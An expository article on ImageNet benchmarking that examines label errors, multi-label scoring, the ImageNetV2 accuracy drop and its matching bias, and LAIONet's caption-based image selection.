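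Separate classes are hardest to justify when their names are near-synonyms. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but ImageNet's images for that class show sunglasses, which have their own class. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, labelled 36% of the training images in the "laptop" class as "laptop" and 45% as "notebook".

OpenCLIP's validation accuracy was 73.5% on the 151 problematic classes and 86.6% on the rest. If it had done as well on the problematic classes as on the rest, its overall accuracy would have been two points higher. Overlap probably accounts for less than two points, because Kisel and colleagues found their groups by starting from classes on which another model made many errors.

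Animals that only specialists can tell apart are another source of label errors. An expert who relabelled the validation images of four related classes found that 68% of the "mink" labels were correct, 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% of "black-footed ferret". Most of the supposed black-footed ferrets were domestic ferrets, which are not on the class list. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites a study that checked the labels of 269 classes, mostly wild animals, with ecologists' help and found that 12% were wrong.

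A model trained on ImageNet can learn which images belong to each class, whatever the class is called, but CLIP models can't because they rely on the class name. All 50 validation images for "canoe" show kayaks, and OpenCLIP got 48% of them right when the class was called "canoe" and 100% when it was called "kayak". Accuracy on "sorrel", ImageNet's name for a reddish-brown horse, rose from 0% to 98% when the class was renamed "common sorrel horse". Comparisons between CLIP and ImageNet-trained models therefore depend partly on how carefully researchers have reworded the class names.

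Exact duplicates are further evidence that classes overlap. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 validation images also appear in the training set, each with a different label there. The organisers had apparently removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. In a subset with carefully checked labels, the training label was also valid for 66% of the images, so those images belonged to both classes.

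The earlier estimate that copies in the training set could raise accuracy by up to 0.7 points assumed that their labels matched those of the validation images. Memorising copies with different labels lowers accuracy instead. On the 797 affected validation images, ResNet-50's accuracy was 26.9% after training with the copies and 40.2% after training without them. Its accuracy on the whole validation set was 76.0% either way.

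### Scoring with several correct labels

An image can also show several objects from the class list. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) had annotators re-examine 10,000 validation images, ten per class. They chose a label for each distinct object from a short list of plausible ones and marked which label described the main object. More than a fifth of the images contained objects from at least two classes.

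Models were about 10 points less accurate on images with more than one object than they were overall. The gap almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues accepted the label of any object in the picture. The gap was similar for all the models, so it affects their accuracy much more than their ranking. On some confusing pairs of classes, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", no model did much better than chance.

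In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the whole validation set. They used six varied models to suggest labels. They kept the original label where all six models agreed with it, and had five crowd workers judge each suggested label for the other 24,889 images. The new label set, ReaL ("reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and leaves out the 3,163 images that ended up with no label. A prediction counts as correct if it matches any of an image's labels.

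| Model | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.56% | 79.01% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10% | 82.94% |
| SimCLR | 76.56% | 82.82% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.24% | 84.79% |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.60% | 87.56% |
| NoisyStudent-L2 | 88.38% | 90.55% |

The new labels hardly changed the ranking. Beyer and colleagues list 29 single models, and only two of the 406 possible pairs swapped places. One of those pairs was ResNet-50 and SimCLR. In both pairs, the models were less than half a point apart on either set of labels.

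The gaps between models changed more. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. From VGG-16 to ResNet-152, errors fell by 23% on the original labels and 28% on ReaL, while from NASNet-A Large to NoisyStudent-L2 they fell by 33% on the original labels and 24% on ReaL. The difference therefore also appears in relative terms, so the best models having less room to improve doesn't fully explain it. Labeling mistakes that remain in ReaL could explain some of it.

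Beyer and colleagues think that strong models have also learned which of several valid labels ImageNet tends to use. Images in the "desktop computer" class usually show a monitor and a keyboard too. Picking a valid label at random for these images would match the original label 30% of the time, but NoisyStudent-L2 matched it 71% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues found 650 images whose ImageNet label was not what most annotators considered the main object. Models still predicted the ImageNet label for these images far more often than chance, so they were not just naming the most prominent object. They had probably learned regularities of the dataset, for example that pictures of a pickelhaube (a spiked helmet) often show a military uniform too. The same regularities could raise accuracy on a new test set with the same classes and search terms.

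Multi-label scoring has its own bias, because annotators usually judge only labels that some earlier model has suggested. A newer model can therefore be marked wrong for a correct answer that nobody has reviewed. Vasudevan and colleagues examined all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B made on a set of 20,000 images with multiple labels. A panel of five people overturned 298 of them, and ViT-3B's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. Greedy Soups scored 98.1% on the corrected labels, and 98.6% once the panel had reviewed its new answers. The best models are now so close that half a point matters, so a fair comparison requires reviewing every model's new answers.

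ImageNetV2 has the same problem, even though its photographs are new. When the panel checked 100 of ViT-3B's apparent mistakes there, 47 were correct answers or had faulty labels, about the same share as on ImageNet. Relabelling does not fully solve the problem either. Kisel and colleagues report that 57% of ImageNet's validation images had been checked by more than one study, but the studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of the full set.

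### Changing the weights or the classes

The easiest remedy is to report accuracy separately for different kinds of class, such as dog breeds. Individual classes have too few images for a precise estimate. With 50 images and an accuracy of about 76%, the margin of error is roughly 12 points either way, and ImageNetV2 has only ten images per class. The dog breeds together have 5,900 validation images, which reduces the margin to about one point.

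Researchers can also recompute the overall score with several sets of class weights. A later study of LAION images, for example, weighted classes by how common they are on the web. If A leads under every set of weights, its lead does not depend on the number of dog breeds. Researchers can also merge classes, by treating every breed as "dog" or by accepting "notebook" for "laptop". Where one class contains another, Vasudevan and colleagues merged them in only one direction, so "Eskimo dog" is a correct answer for a Siberian husky, but "Siberian husky" is not necessarily correct for an Eskimo dog.

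All these methods work with existing models, but they can only regroup ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they cannot show how the models would rank on cleats or anything else it leaves out.

Testing an ordinary classifier on new classes requires changing the model. Its last layer computes one score per class:

score for class k = w_k · h + b_k

Here h is the list of numbers the network uses to represent the image, and w_k and b_k are the weights it learned for class k. A class that was not in the training data has no such weights, so the network cannot predict it. Predicting new classes requires adding a new output layer and training it on labelled images of those classes.

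When only the new layer is trained, h still comes from a network that learned to separate ImageNet's classes, including its 118 dog breeds, so a design that suits ImageNet may keep its advantage. Training the whole network from scratch removes this influence, but it requires a large new training set and tests the design rather than the original ImageNet model.

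## Human annotation and the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2

Crowd workers decided which new photographs went into ImageNetV2, as they had for the original dataset. Small differences in this selection step can change every model's accuracy by several points, and may well account for most of the 11 to 14 points that models lose on ImageNetV2.

### A test for overfitting to the validation set

Recht and colleagues made ImageNetV2 to test whether years of tuning had overfitted models to the images in the original validation set. If so, the models' accuracy would fall on new images.

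Accuracy can also fall for other reasons, so they split the difference in error rate into three parts. Let S be the original test set and S′ the new one, let D and D′ be the distributions that the two sets come from, and let L be a model's error rate:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

- The first part is the adaptivity gap. Tuning on S can make the error on S lower than it would be on fresh images of exactly the same kind.
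- The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new images differ systematically from the old ones.
- The third is the generalization gap, which is the luck of the draw in which images ended up in S′.

Sampling error is too small to explain the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2. With 10,000 images, it shifts the measured accuracy by at most about one percentage point in either direction at 95% confidence, and by at most two points at 99.99%.

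Nobody can separate the other two gaps for a single model, so Recht and colleagues compared many. The fitted line had a slope of 1.11, which means the later, more heavily tuned models did not lose more accuracy than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was the main cause of the drop, but they acknowledge that their test would miss overfitting if tuning had raised every model's score by about the same amount.

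A cross-validation experiment makes this less likely. Recht and colleagues took five groups of 50,000 images from the training set. For each group, they trained a ResNet-50 on the old validation images and all the other training images, then tested it on that group. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses, was about 92.6% on all five groups, 92.5% on the usual validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. If tuning to the validation images had added several points to ResNet-50's accuracy on them, its accuracy should have been lower on the five groups. The experiment isn't conclusive, because researchers also tune their settings for high accuracy on the training images.

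### From Flickr candidates to 10,000 images

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 in five steps:

1. They searched Flickr for each synonym of a class, mostly among pictures from the year after July 2012, when the ImageNet organisers released the final data. They avoided the original period because ImageNet might already have used up its best pictures. They also sorted the results by upload date, since Flickr's "relevance" order may itself rely on models trained on ImageNet. This gave 208,145 candidates.
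2. They showed crowd workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select those that contained the class. At least ten workers saw each grid, which also included at least three original validation images of the class and three of a similar class.
3. For every image, they computed the selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it.
4. For each class, they sorted the original images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in the same proportions. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones would come from that bin.
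5. They went through the result by hand, replaced wrong or untypical images, and repeated this until nothing changed, which took 33 rounds.

They matched each class separately because selection frequencies differ a lot between classes. Most workers selected pictures of African elephants, but many took "nail" to mean fingernails and passed over pictures of metal nails.

The hand review raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the new set by about four points, so it did not cause the accuracy drop. In one early version of the set, about half of the great white shark images showed statues or museum models, which are less common in the original set, so the reviewers replaced some of them with images of live sharks.

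The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on the original data to 90% on ImageNetV2. The winner of the 2013 competition had scored 89% on the original data, so Recht and colleagues describe the drop as equal to about five years of progress. The ranking hardly changed. Among more than 60 models, ResNet-152 stayed 21st, and one version of VGG-19 went from 43rd to 44th.

### Three ways to choose from the same candidates

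To see how much the annotation step matters, Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates. One contains images that at least 70% of workers selected, and the other contains the ten most-selected images in each class. The table gives average changes in accuracy from the original validation set, in percentage points.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy | Change in top-5 accuracy |
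|---|---|---|---|
| Match the original images (the standard ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Ten most-selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

Average accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and last of the three sets, even though the reviewers removed wrong labels from all of them. This is about the same as the difference between the best and worst convolutional networks since AlexNet. The size of an accuracy drop on a new test set therefore means little unless we know how strictly people selected the images. The ranking of models depends much less on this strictness, since a model's new accuracy closely follows its old accuracy on all three sets.

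Recht and colleagues concluded that models fail to generalize to images slightly harder than those in the original set. This is puzzling because, in their own annotation task, the average selection frequency was 0.71 for the original validation images and 0.73 for ImageNetV2, so ImageNetV2 should have been slightly easier.

### How matching on a noisy measurement goes wrong

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a likely explanation in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it. Recht and colleagues could only observe the share among the ten or so workers who saw it.

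Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching coins. Pile A contains rigged coins that always land heads, and pile B contains fair coins. To find coins in pile B that behave like those in pile A, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the pile B coins that land heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will pass. The chosen coins have the same ten-flip record as the rigged ones, but they are still fair and would land heads only about half the time if flipped again.

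The Flickr candidates are like pile B because they include many poor pictures, whereas the original ImageNet images had already passed one selection by crowd workers. If eight of ten workers select an image, it is more likely to be a mediocre picture that scored well by chance if it came from Flickr than if it came from ImageNet. Matching the two sets on observed selection frequency therefore picks new images whose true selection frequency is lower than that of the originals.

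Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case. They assume that the true frequencies of Flickr candidates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, with mean α/(α + β). They also assume that the true frequencies of ImageNet images follow Beta(α + 1, β), which has a higher mean, and that each image gets n votes.

To match the two sets, one accepts a candidate with k votes with a probability proportional to

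(share of ImageNet images with k votes) / (share of Flickr candidates with k votes)

For these two distributions, the ratio is proportional to k + α. A candidate with true frequency s gets ns votes on average, so its overall chance of acceptance is proportional to ns + α. A perfect match would require a chance proportional to s alone. The extra α lets in too many candidates with a low true frequency, and the accepted images end up with the distribution

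n/(n + α + β) · Beta(α + 1, β) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · Beta(α, β)

The first term is the ImageNet distribution, which is the target. The second is the distribution of the unfiltered Flickr candidates.

Take α = β = 2 and n = 10. The mean true frequency is then 2/4 = 0.500 for Flickr candidates and 3/5 = 0.600 for ImageNet images. The weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so the mean of the accepted images is

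10/14 × 0.600 + 4/14 × 0.500 = 0.571

instead of the intended 0.600. The result is the same as if 29% of the new test set had come straight from the Flickr search. A candidate with a true frequency of 0.8 should be eight times as likely to get in as one with 0.1. Here it is only (8 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 3.3 times as likely.

With 40 votes per image, the mean would be 0.591, and it would approach 0.600 as the number of votes grows. The votes used for matching cannot be used to detect the shortfall, because the matching procedure makes the observed frequencies agree.

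### New votes and a second look at the old ones

To test this explanation, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge every ImageNetV2 image and a subset of the original validation images. Each grid of 48 images contained ten from each of the two sets, 22 other Flickr images and six controls. On average, workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7% of the time. The rate for ImageNetV2 was thus 4.5 points lower than for the original images, whereas it had been two points higher in the first measurement.

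The original images' score had also risen, from 71% to 85%, so the two annotation tasks were not equivalent. Engstrom and colleagues paid more and admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95%. They argue that these differences should affect both sets about equally, because workers could not tell which set an image came from.

They also looked for the bias in the votes that Recht and colleagues had collected, where the set-up could not differ. They made three checks:

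- Matching with five votes per image instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise in the votes causes part of it.
- When they matched with five votes and used the remaining votes as a check, the average selection frequency of the chosen images fell from 0.71 to 0.69.
- They removed weak candidates before matching, keeping only those that at least two of four spare workers had selected. The matched set had almost the same average frequency as before on the votes used for matching, but models were about three points more accurate on it.

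The third check is the most convincing. If matching worked, it would not matter which pool the candidates came from.

The second check, however, found a gap of only two points in selection frequency, less than half the gap in the new annotations. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the average gap is a poor guide to the effect on accuracy. For example, if half of the workers had ignored the images and selected nothing, the gap would halve, but the images would be just as hard for models. That is a fair point, but the old votes still establish only that the bias exists, and the estimate of its size depends on the new annotations.

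### Correcting the drop

Engstrom and colleagues estimated the effect on accuracy by reweighting the ImageNetV2 images so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original images. Suppose a model scores 80% on the original set, where 80% of the images are clear, and 68% on the new set, where 60% are. It gets 80% of the clear images in the new set right and 50% of the unclear ones. If 80% of the new images had been clear, it would have scored 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74%. The difference in clarity accounts for six of the 12 points it lost.

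With n votes per image, the same calculation is

adjusted accuracy = sum over k of (accuracy on ImageNetV2 images with k votes) × (share of original images with k votes)

This simple version still uses observed frequencies, so it has the same bias as the original matching, though the bias is smaller with 40 votes than with ten. Engstrom and colleagues therefore tried two further corrections.

| Method | Remaining drop, in points | Main assumption |
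|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 | – |
| Reweighting by observed frequency, with 40 votes | 5.7 | 40 votes come close enough to the true frequency |
| The same, with a jackknife correction | 4.6 | The remaining bias is roughly proportional to 1/n |
| A statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 | The true frequencies follow a mixture of three Beta distributions, and accuracy varies smoothly with them |

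The jackknife is a standard method for reducing bias. It repeats the calculation with each vote left out in turn, to see how much the result changes between 39 votes and 40, and extrapolates from there to an unlimited number:

estimated bias = (n − 1) × (average result with one vote left out − result with all votes)

In these data, the bias seems to shrink in a way that makes the jackknife correct too little, so the true remaining drop is probably below 4.6 points. The last method avoids the extrapolation by finding the distribution of true frequencies that best explains the observed votes, then estimating accuracy at each true frequency. The results held when Engstrom and colleagues varied the number of parameters.

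Most of the reduction does not depend on these refinements, since simple reweighting accounts for 6.0 of the 8.1 points that the last method explains. Reweighting assumes little more than that the new annotations were made in the same way for both sets.

All three corrections treat workers as interchangeable, although some tick more images than others regardless of what the images show. Engstrom and colleagues expect that allowing for this would explain more of the drop. They also point out that two groups of workers approved the original images, those who first selected them and those who judged them again years later, while only the later group approved the ImageNetV2 images. If people's idea of a class changed in between, the original images would be more typical even at the same measured frequency.

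The correction does not make the models more robust, because ImageNetV2's labels are mostly valid and models still get more of its images wrong. Engstrom and colleagues agree with Recht and colleagues that models are sensitive to selection frequency, but disagree about whether the new set matched the old one. The 12-point drop is therefore a reasonable measure of how much accuracy models lose on somewhat less typical photographs, but it overstates what they would lose on a new set that matched the validation set.

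The correction also weakens the evidence against mild overfitting. It lowers the slope of the line relating old and new accuracy from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. Strong overfitting would make later models lose more accuracy than earlier ones, and they still don't. But a slope slightly below 1 is now within the margin of error, so mild overfitting could account for some of the remaining 3.6-point drop.

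Matching bias cannot fully explain replication drops. Recht and colleagues also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, but two graduate students chose the images instead of crowd workers, so there were no selection frequencies to match. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 points, and the ranking of models again barely changed.

### People's accuracy on both sets

If ImageNetV2's images are harder, they might be harder for people too. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this. Its authors include the four researchers who made ImageNetV2, but it is not a reply to Engstrom and colleagues, whose work it does not mention.

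Five of the authors learned the 1,000 classes by practising on validation images that they kept out of the test. They also wrote a guide to 431 of the classes and consulted a dog-show judge about the breeds. Each then labelled 1,000 images from the original validation set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. They could look at 100 training images per class and had no time limit, but spent a median of 26 seconds per image.

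An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label. To find the valid labels, three of the five annotators had earlier reviewed every prediction that 72 models made on about 40,000 images. All five later also reviewed the human answers on the 2,000 test images.

| | Original validation set | ImageNetV2 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp, a network trained partly on adversarial images | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
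| FixRes, pre-trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

No person's accuracy fell by as much as one percentage point on ImageNetV2, while all 72 models fell by between five and eight points. With 1,000 images per set, the margin of error on each person's drop is about two points, so a small real drop is possible, but one as large as the models' is very unlikely.

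Being near the maximum score does not by itself explain why human accuracy held steady, because Person A was less accurate than AdvProp on the original images and still lost only 0.8 points. Familiarity with the images is not a good explanation either. Persons A, B and C had seen them while reviewing labels at least six months earlier, but D and E had not and got similar results.

The five annotators were not typical, however. At least three of them had helped make ImageNetV2, whose makers checked its images by hand, so they may have been unusually likely to agree with its labels. Shankar and colleagues suggest repeating the test with people who have less training.

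These results can be consistent with the finding that crowd workers select ImageNetV2's images less often, because the tasks differ. A crowd worker glances over 48 pictures and may skip a dog that is small or half hidden, while a trained person with a guide and plenty of time will usually work out what it is. ImageNetV2's images are therefore probably less typical but still recognisable, and this affects models more than it affects careful people.

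People and models also tend to get different images wrong. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 wrong, including 19 of objects. On objects alone, Person C scored 99.1% on the original set and 99.8% on ImageNetV2, while FixRes fell from 95.0% to 89.1%.

### Images with several correct labels

The drop in this experiment is smaller than the usual 11 to 14 points, so part of the usual drop may come from allowing only one correct label per image. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* that the single-label rule explains most of the drop. By their count, about 48% of ImageNetV2's images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the original validation images. Models would then lose points much more often on ImageNetV2 for naming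 a valid object other than the labelled one.

Across 315 models, accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet when each image had only one correct label. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point.

They also used a stricter measure. If an image had three valid labels, for example, they took the model's top three guesses and checked how many were right. They then averaged the scores separately for images with one label, two labels and so on, and gave each group equal weight. On this measure, the drop was 0 to 6 points.

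The main weakness is that the two sets of labels come from different procedures. For the original images, Anzaku and colleagues used the ReaL labels from Beyer and colleagues, and nobody had checked about half of those images for further labels.

The ImageNetV2 labels come from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions*, an earlier study by the same group. A strong model proposed 20 labels for each image, compared with eight in the ReaL procedure. Two people judged each of the 10,000 images, and more experienced annotators then reviewed 6,425 of them. This more thorough search would have found more labels even if the two sets of photographs had been equally cluttered. More valid labels make it easier for an answer to count as correct, which shrinks the accuracy drop.

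A fair comparison needs the same procedure for both sets, which Shankar and colleagues used. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* reports that they found several valid labels for 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 images, in samples of 1,000 each. That difference is about four percentage points instead of 32.

The effect on accuracy would also be small. Tsipras and colleagues' results imply that, when only one label counts as correct, models are roughly 12 points less accurate on images with several objects than on other images. At that rate, raising the share of such images by 4.4 percentage points would lower accuracy by about half a point, whereas raising it by 32 would lower accuracy by nearly four.

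Accepting several labels per image reduces the accuracy drop in percentage points, but it also reduces the error on both test sets. With the original labels, ResNet-50 has an error of 23.9% on ImageNet, and the fitted line predicts 35.7% on ImageNetV2. When Shankar and colleagues counted any valid label as correct, its error rose from 15.8% to 24.3%. Both increases are about half, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that ResNet-50 handles the new images better than its ordinary scores suggest.

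The stricter measure also has problems. It gives every group equal weight, so the few images with five labels count as much in total as the many with one. The published formula does not match the published scores. It gives credit for each of the 1,000 classes that a model correctly leaves out, so a model with two wrong guesses on an image with two labels would still score 99.6%. Anzaku and colleagues list scores of 67% to 75% for the ten best models on a related test, so they must have calculated something else.

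These results don't fully support their conclusion that models do equally well or better on ImageNetV2 on average. Even among images with the same number of labels, they found that models mostly scored lower on ImageNetV2 by the stricter measure. Using single labels probably makes the drop look larger in percentage points, but it doesn't explain why models make so many more errors on ImageNetV2 even though people don't.

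### Effects on the ranking of models

Annotation has much less effect on how models rank. The ranking was nearly the same under all three of Recht and colleagues' selection rules, and Engstrom and colleagues' adjusted accuracy still rises steadily with original accuracy. Shankar and colleagues also found few changes in rank when they accepted several labels for an image.

Model rankings can change when models must name more than one object. Anzaku and colleagues pasted between two and nine objects, cut out of ImageNet pictures, onto a black background and scored models on how many they named. The ten best models on this test ranked between 8th and 81st of the 315 models on ordinary accuracy. But their ordinary accuracies were close together, between 86.3% and 88.8%, and pasted objects on black are far from normal photographs. The result is a reason for caution about small differences between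 leading models more than evidence that rankings generally reverse.

Human annotation could still be a confound even though rankings are stable across these versions of ImageNetV2. In every version, people looked at each picture and confirmed that it showed the class. If some model designs do well mainly on pictures that people find clear, they could keep their lead under all three selection rules. Ruling this out would require images that nobody had selected in this way.

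### Better ways to replicate a test set

A new replication can avoid much of the trouble with ImageNetV2.

Researchers should match images with one set of votes and check the match with another. With ten votes per image, they could match on five and check with the other five. This reveals the bias but does not remove it, and matching on fewer votes makes the bias worse.

**Using more annotators** reduces the share of the new set that is effectively unfiltered. In the Beta example, it falls from 29% with ten votes per image to 9% with 40 and 4% with 100. But the cost rises in proportion to the number of votes, and Recht and colleagues had more than 200,000 candidate images.

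**Correcting the bias afterwards** is the only one of these remedies that works for a test set already in use, such as ImageNetV2. It needs many new votes on both sets, and the estimated accuracy drop depends somewhat on the statistical assumptions, as the range from 5.7 to 3.6 points shows. It is best to report the simple reweighted figure alongside the others.

**One annotation task for old and new images.** If workers see both sets mixed in random order, the pay, instructions and year of annotation affect both sets. Using one procedure to list the valid labels for both sets has the same benefit, and would have made Anzaku and colleagues' comparison much more informative. A shared procedure does not undo the selection that the original images have already passed.

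The cleanest solution has to be set up when the benchmark is created. Recht and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's makers collect and annotate more images than they need, split them at random, and keep one part secret for several years. The two parts then need no matching, because the same people selected all the images in the same way, and a drop in accuracy larger than chance would explain would be clear evidence of overfitting. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden set for ImageNet.

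## Choosing images by sight or by caption

People who choose images by looking at them decide what a class looks like as well as which labels are right. For example, a crowd worker may skip a heart-shaped pillow even though it is a pillow. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2025) argues that choosing by sight made ImageNet's images of each class unusually alike. The paper compares ImageNet with LAIONet, a dataset made by searching LAION-400M for ImageNet's classes and choosing images by their captions alone.

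### Two causal graphs

Shirali and Hardt draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, for each dataset. In both graphs, the class influences the image and the caption, which may also be linked directly. In LAIONet's graph, the only arrow into selection comes from the caption. ImageNet's graph has a second arrow into selection, from the image, because workers saw each picture before approving it. A search engine that ranks pictures partly by their visual content would also add an arrow from image to selection.

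When selection depends only on the caption, the caption is an "information bottleneck". For a class y, the selected images then follow

p(image | selected, y) = sum over captions t of p(image | t, y) × p(t | selected, y)

Selecting by caption affects only the last factor, the mix of captions, so it can't favour one picture over another with the same caption. If captions contain little about how an object looks, the selected images will be close to a random sample of the class.

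When selection also depends on the image, the formula is

p(image | selected, y) ∝ p(image | y) × p(selected | image, y)

A picture that annotators are twice as likely to approve then becomes twice as common relative to the others.

Suppose half of all pillow pictures show non-rectangular pillows, and one in five of those pictures has a caption that mentions the shape. Rejecting every picture with such a caption would still leave non-rectangular pillows in 40 of every 90 pictures, or 44%. Annotators who see the pictures could reject all the non-rectangular pillows.

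### Building LAIONet

Shirali and Hardt built the dataset in three steps:

1. **Word match.** They kept pairs whose caption contains at least one of a synset's synonyms. About 21 million of LAION's 400 million pairs passed.
2. **Meaning.** They joined the synset's name and dictionary definition into one text and used CLIP's text encoder to compare it with the caption. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.82, where 1 is the maximum.
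3. **Exclusions.** They removed images that matched several classes and images that LAION marks as unsafe. They also removed the 1.1% of images in which the class name appears as writing, since the caption may refer to the writing instead of an object.

The second step is meant to catch words with several meanings. For example, WordNet lists "puma" as a synonym of "cougar", but on the web the word usually means the brand. A threshold above 0.82 would have left many classes without any images.

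LAIONet has 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The classes differ greatly in size. Three in ten have fewer than 75 images, and one in twenty has fewer than six.

### Accuracy on LAIONet

Shirali and Hardt tested ImageNet-trained models from four families, including ResNets and vision transformers. They also made a second version of the dataset with MPNet, a language model that compares sentences and has no image encoder. They made smaller versions too, with only the 50 closest captions per class.

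| Version of LAIONet | Images | Classes | Drop in accuracy from ImageNet, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions compared with CLIP | 822,000 | 915 | 5–12 |
| Captions compared with MPNet | 831,000 | 938 | 10–15 |
| CLIP, 50 closest captions per class | 39,000 | 915 | 7–10 for strong models |
| MPNet, 50 closest captions per class | 41,000 | 938 | 7–10 for strong models |

The models' ranking changes much less than their accuracy. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) cites LAIONet as one of several datasets on which accuracy drops by a large amount but rankings remain stable.

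These accuracies give every class equal weight, as ImageNet does. Shirali and Hardt also computed a frequency-weighted accuracy:

weighted accuracy = sum over classes k of (share of LAIONet images in class k) × (accuracy on class k)

If a model gets 90% of a rare class right and 60% of a class nine times as common, its accuracy is 75% when the classes are weighted equally and 63% when they are weighted by frequency. On LAIONet, weighting by frequency lowered accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points. It also lowered accuracy on ImageNet's own images, so at least part of that drop comes from which classes are common rather than from image selection. Shirali and Hardt suggest that common objects come in more varieties, which makes them harder to recognise.

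They take the class frequencies to reflect how common the objects are on the web and probably in the world. But caption frequencies also depend on how people use words. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) matched LAION captions to 100 ImageNet classes by words alone and found 68,186 matches for "spindle" but only 14,246 for "lion". LAIONet's similarity threshold should remove many such false matches, but the remaining frequencies are still only a rough guide to how common the objects are in the world.

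Shirali and Hardt report that CLIP's accuracy, without any training on ImageNet, differs by only 2 points between LAIONet and ImageNet, suggesting that LAIONet's images are not simply harder to recognise. This is weak evidence, because CLIP helped to choose LAIONet's images twice. LAION's makers kept only images that CLIP matched to their captions, and Shirali and Hardt then kept only those whose captions CLIP's text encoder matched to the class. CLIP is therefore likely to classify the remaining images correctly. Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that using the text encoder may have given CLIP an advantage.

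### Variety within each class

Shirali and Hardt's own explanation for the drop is that LAIONet's images are more varied. They measure this by intra-class similarity, the average similarity between two images of the same class:

intra-class similarity = average of cos(e_i, e_j) over pairs of images i and j in the class

Here e_i is the list of numbers CLIP uses to represent image i. The similarity was significantly lower in LAIONet than in ImageNet in almost two-thirds of the classes, and in more than 70% of them when the captions were chosen with MPNet. Models also did worse on the classes in which LAIONet was more varied than ImageNet.

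Some of the examples show real variety. ImageNet's pillows are mostly rectangular, and models fail on pillows of other shapes. They also fail on boletes (a kind of mushroom) in a frying pan and on thimbles among other objects.

But wrong labels can also make the images in a class more varied and lower a model's accuracy. ImageNet's "brass" class means a memorial plaque, while LAIONet's images for it show all sorts of brass objects. These look less alike than plaques do, and a model loses accuracy when it correctly identifies them as something else. Shirali and Hardt reply that the classes with the largest losses, where such mismatches are typical, are a very small share of the total. A few wrong images in each of many classes could still contribute to both the variety and the accuracy drop.

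### Whether the pictures influenced selection

The comparison with LAIONet can't show by itself that human choice made ImageNet less varied, because the two datasets also come from different sources. Shirali and Hardt therefore ran further tests.

The three variants of ImageNetV2 differ mainly in how strictly workers selected the images. The variant with the lowest selection frequency was about as varied as LAIONet, and most models lost about as much accuracy on it as on LAIONet. As selection frequency rose, the images became more similar to each other and to ImageNet's.

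This is the most convincing of the tests on existing datasets. Recht and colleagues had removed wrong labels from all three variants by hand, so mislabelled pictures probably don't explain the extra variety. The result also fits Engstrom and colleagues' finding that the standard ImageNetV2 has a lower true selection frequency than the original. The test does not measure how much variety the first annotators removed from ImageNet itself.

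If workers had selected images without looking at them, an image's text should explain why it is in ImageNet. Shirali and Hardt checked this with ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet photographs whose original Flickr text Fang and colleagues had recovered to study CLIP's robustness.

A 2011 release of the full ImageNet database includes a web address for every image. Fang and colleagues kept the Flickr addresses for the 1,000 competition classes, which gave 642,147 images covering every class except "teddy bear". They then removed any text containing profanity and any images outside the competition's training set. The remaining images make up 36% of the training set.

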